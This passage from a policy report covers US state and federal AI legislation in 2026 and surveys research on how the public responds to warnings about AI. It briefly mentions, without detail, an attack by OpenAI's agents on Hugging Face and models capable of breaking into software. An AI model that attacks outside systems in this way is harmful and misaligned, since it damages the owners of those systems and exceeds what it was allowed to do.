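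Proposals for outside audits also predate the July attack, though the attack may have made audits easier to defend. Early in 2025, Californian legislators introduced SB 813, on independent checks of AI models, and AB 1405, on the auditors themselves. California left audits out of SB 53, but Illinois's SB 315 includes them.

In Utah the White House helped stop Fiefia's bill, HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much like SB 53. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting senator in a Republican primary in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%, though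 voters may have had other reasons to choose him.

Four months after that letter, the same administration forced Fable offline. The administration was therefore willing to restrict AI when it controlled the restriction, and seems to have objected more to rules that states would write and enforce.

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, argues that differing state rules are hardest on small businesses. This is close to Sacks's objection, but Schruers uses it to argue for a single national standard. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision, outlined on 19 November, would let stricter state laws stand. If it passes in that form, states' choices will continue to matter. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California carries out SB 53 will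 affect AI governance worldwide.

| Response, July to December 2026 | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry and trade commission probe | 1 | Officials asked questions |
| Review of GPT-6 Astra | 2 in form, perhaps close to 4 in effect | OpenAI volunteered, but may have felt it needed approval |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | 0 | OpenAI announced it as its own decision |
| White House accord | 2 | Companies signed voluntarily |
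| Demand for incident reports | 1 in form, close to 3 in effect | Officials threatened consequences without a new law |
| Federal bills | 0 so far | Congress had passed none by 4 December |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 3 | It includes audits |
| Blacklisting of Megaspeed | 4, for chips only | Suppliers need a licence to sell to it |

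## How the public responds to warnings about AI

In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted binding rules for AI. If warnings helped create that support, and legislators respond to it, labelling a model as dangerous could lead to restrictions even when the officials who first hear the warning do nothing. Experiments suggest that warnings make people slightly more worried about catastrophe, and surveys show that worried people favour regulation. The link between public opinion and legislation is much weaker.

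### What people take from a warning about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed in content but not in tone.

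Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Each rise is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. Without that adjustment, about three of the 69 would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold.

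Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing, which would suit AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after the adjustment. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

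However, people answering a survey don't have to choose between worrying about extinction and worrying about present harms. Congressional committees have limited time, so extinction warnings could still take committee time away from present harms, even if they don't make readers worry less about those harms. The experiments also can't show how long the added worry lasts.

A live talk can also change people's minds, at least in the short term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard before and after Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the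 ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

This is weak evidence about the general public because the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. But if newcomers do react most, a developer's later warnings should change fewer minds than its first.

### Whether such warnings mobilise people

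Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people believe warnings about extinction from AI but do not act on them. The four writers advocate stronger AI regulation, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues use Google searches as part of their evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. But Google Trends shows searches relative to a peak, so a large spike in 2025 can make earlier interest look negligible. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search figures are volatile and may not predict lasting political action.

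They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A message scored well if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Extinction was the lowest-scoring theme overall, and the lowest or second-lowest for most groups of respondents.

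This method separates messages better than asking people to rate each one, because respondents can't give them all high ratings. But a ranking can't show whether a low-ranked message has any effect, since someone who finds all 18 persuasive must still put some of them last. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole score for mental health. Finally, the researchers asked people what would move them to act but didn't observe whether they acted.

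Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They took these ideas from research on other subjects and concede that nobody has tested them directly on warnings about AI.

None of the six themes covered computer security, which was the subject of Anthropic's warning about Mythos and OpenAI's warning about Astra. The closest theme, weapons of mass destruction, did moderately well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A warning about hacking might therefore reach some conservatives whom a warning about extinction would not, but this is a guess based on responses to a different threat.

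### What people want from regulation

Most polls ask whether people support regulation, and most people say yes. A conjoint experiment asks them to choose between packages, which reveals how much each feature matters to them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. It worked as follows:

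1. Respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in workplaces, policing or war.
2. They saw two invented proposals for regulating it. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.
3. They chose one proposal and rated both on a seven-point scale.
4. The researchers compared how often people chose proposals with a given feature, averaging over all the other features.

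People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference for safety, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. If each feature was randomised independently, a little over 60% of people chose safety when one proposal put safety first and the other innovation. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

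People in all seven countries leaned towards safety, though in China the difference could have been due to chance. Americans preferred government authority to self-regulation and had no clear preference between national and international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to the companies. The experiment did not cover the release of frontier models, so it shows general priorities rather than support for any measure governments considered in 2026.

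Older, better-educated and richer people were more likely to support regulation, as were people who knew more about AI or thought it risky. Political ideology made no significant difference. By contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that support for legal rules depended on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's planned law was adequate. It used a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 and measured political alignment by how people intended to vote, which may capture attitudes to a particular government's policy as well as ideology.

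Perceived risk is the most consistent predictor of support for restricting AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. People who were one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) more worried about AI were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing its development and 0.59 more supportive of banning some advanced forms of it.

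These results allow a rough estimate of what a warning might achieve. Suppose that answers on Hoes and Gilardi's five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is an assumed figure. Their extinction headlines then raised perceived risk by about 0.2 standard deviations. If Bullock and colleagues' link is entirely causal, support for slowing AI would rise by

0.2 × 0.49 ≈ 0.1 standard deviations,

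or about 0.16 points on their seven-point scale. The real effect could well be smaller, because people who already favour regulation may be readier to call AI risky. Repeated warnings over several years could add up to more.

### How people read companies' motives

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults, which the polling company ran at its own expense on 18–19 June 2026. Of those surveyed, 43.3% thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry mainly served the companies, and 9.1% thought they mainly protected the public. Another 14.8% saw both motives equally, and 32.8% were unsure. Among people who had an opinion, almost two-thirds chose the companies' interests.

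Fable 5 was offline at the time because of the export ban. News of the dispute may have made people more suspicious of Anthropic or more sympathetic to it, but no earlier poll asked the same question, so nobody can tell which. Most people were probably not following the dispute closely. When Verasight asked whom they trusted more to judge the model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough to answer.

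Despite this suspicion, 80% of respondents in the same poll wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system, which Amodei had asked for eight days earlier. An official may discount a warning because the developer could profit from the rule it proposes, but many voters apparently doubt the developer's motives and want the rule anyway. Consistent with this, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less keen on slowing AI down, so distrust of the industry may increase demand for regulation.

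### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, designed and ran a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026, just before the ban. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the question. Support for a ban depended even more on the alternative the institute offered.

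| Proposal | Alternative | Chose the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres without AI rules | 57% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% |

Depending on the question, either most voters or only a fifth would ban more powerful AI, so both supporters and opponents of a ban could truthfully cite the institute's poll. The institute's interpretation that voters were mostly rejecting the unregulated option is sensible. Its respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, which makes the exact percentages less reliable than the large differences between questions.

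Poll results also depend on the answer options. Verasight found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before release, while the institute found 71% support for compulsory safety tests before release. Verasight's respondents had to support or oppose the idea, but the institute also let people say they were not sure. Excluding the unsure respondents raises the institute's figure to about 85%, so most of the gap may come from the different answer options.

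### Who gives the warning

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives people the same warning about an AI model but attributes it to different sources, such as a company, a scientist or an official. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether a warning is more persuasive coming from the developer, because it seems to go against the company's interest, or less persuasive, because it might be advertising.

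The closest available evidence comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. In these "dial tests", participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and far more participants took the danger seriously.

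That suggests an incident persuades people better than a chief executive does, but the comparison is not rigorous. Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the message between rounds. It also does not report how many people took part or who paid for the research. It may matter more that most participants had never heard of the Hugging Face attack, weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, so many of the voters whom the summer's most serious incident might have persuaded did not know about it.

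Researchers have studied legislators less. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and others only described the think tank. The researchers then counted who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar. Stories drew as much engagement as expert information, which may help explain why one vivid case can hold a legislator's attention as well as a long system card. But a click measures interest rather than support for a law, and it may have come from a member of staff. All the emails came from the same organisation, so the experiment could not test whether the source mattered.

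*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose in both parties and became a majority view among Republicans. The most likely cause is ChatGPT, which was released between the two surveys. But the second survey ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, when Altman asked the Senate to require licences for AI and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

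### Why broad support may not produce a law

Voters can support a rule without caring much about it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When voters rank an issue low, politicians can ignore majority opinion at little political risk and listen to whoever lobbies them.

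A popular rule can lose a politician votes if its opponents are more likely than its supporters to change their vote over it. Suppose 80% of voters support a rule but only one in 20 of them would change their vote because of it, while 10% oppose it and half of them would. A legislator who backs the rule would gain up to 4% of the electorate and lose up to 5%. She could lose more if the opponents include companies that can pay for advertising against her.

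AI had become more important to American voters by November 2026, if the exit poll cited earlier is accurate. More than half of voters in that poll gave heavy weight to AI and data centres, but the question combined the two subjects. A voter angry about a data centre near her home may want a say over where companies build, which would do nothing to control a model that can break into software.

Even when people agree on a goal, legislators still have to argue over the details. Voters in the poll chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the pollsters did not ask them to choose between government evaluators and private auditors, which is one of the main differences between the bills before Congress. Hatz and colleagues say the lack of consensus in Congress is the biggest obstacle to a comprehensive law. They also found that local officials of the two parties disagreed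 more about policies than about AI's likely effects, so a warning that convinces both parties of the danger may still leave them divided over what to do about it.

State legislatures can also turn public support into law, and voters seem to approve of their doing so. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would have barred states from regulating AI, and half wanted states to act until Congress did. But a White House letter helped stop Utah's bill, so a popular idea can fail in the states too when a powerful opponent cares about it more than its supporters do.

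Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigns about everyday harms could eventually produce rules that also cover catastrophic ones. For example, parents' anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to compulsory testing and independent audits, which a regulator could later apply to hacking or biological weapons. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a general environmental policy. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. If a law on dangerous models does come about this way, the public pressure behind it may come more from worries about children and jobs than from what developers say about their models.
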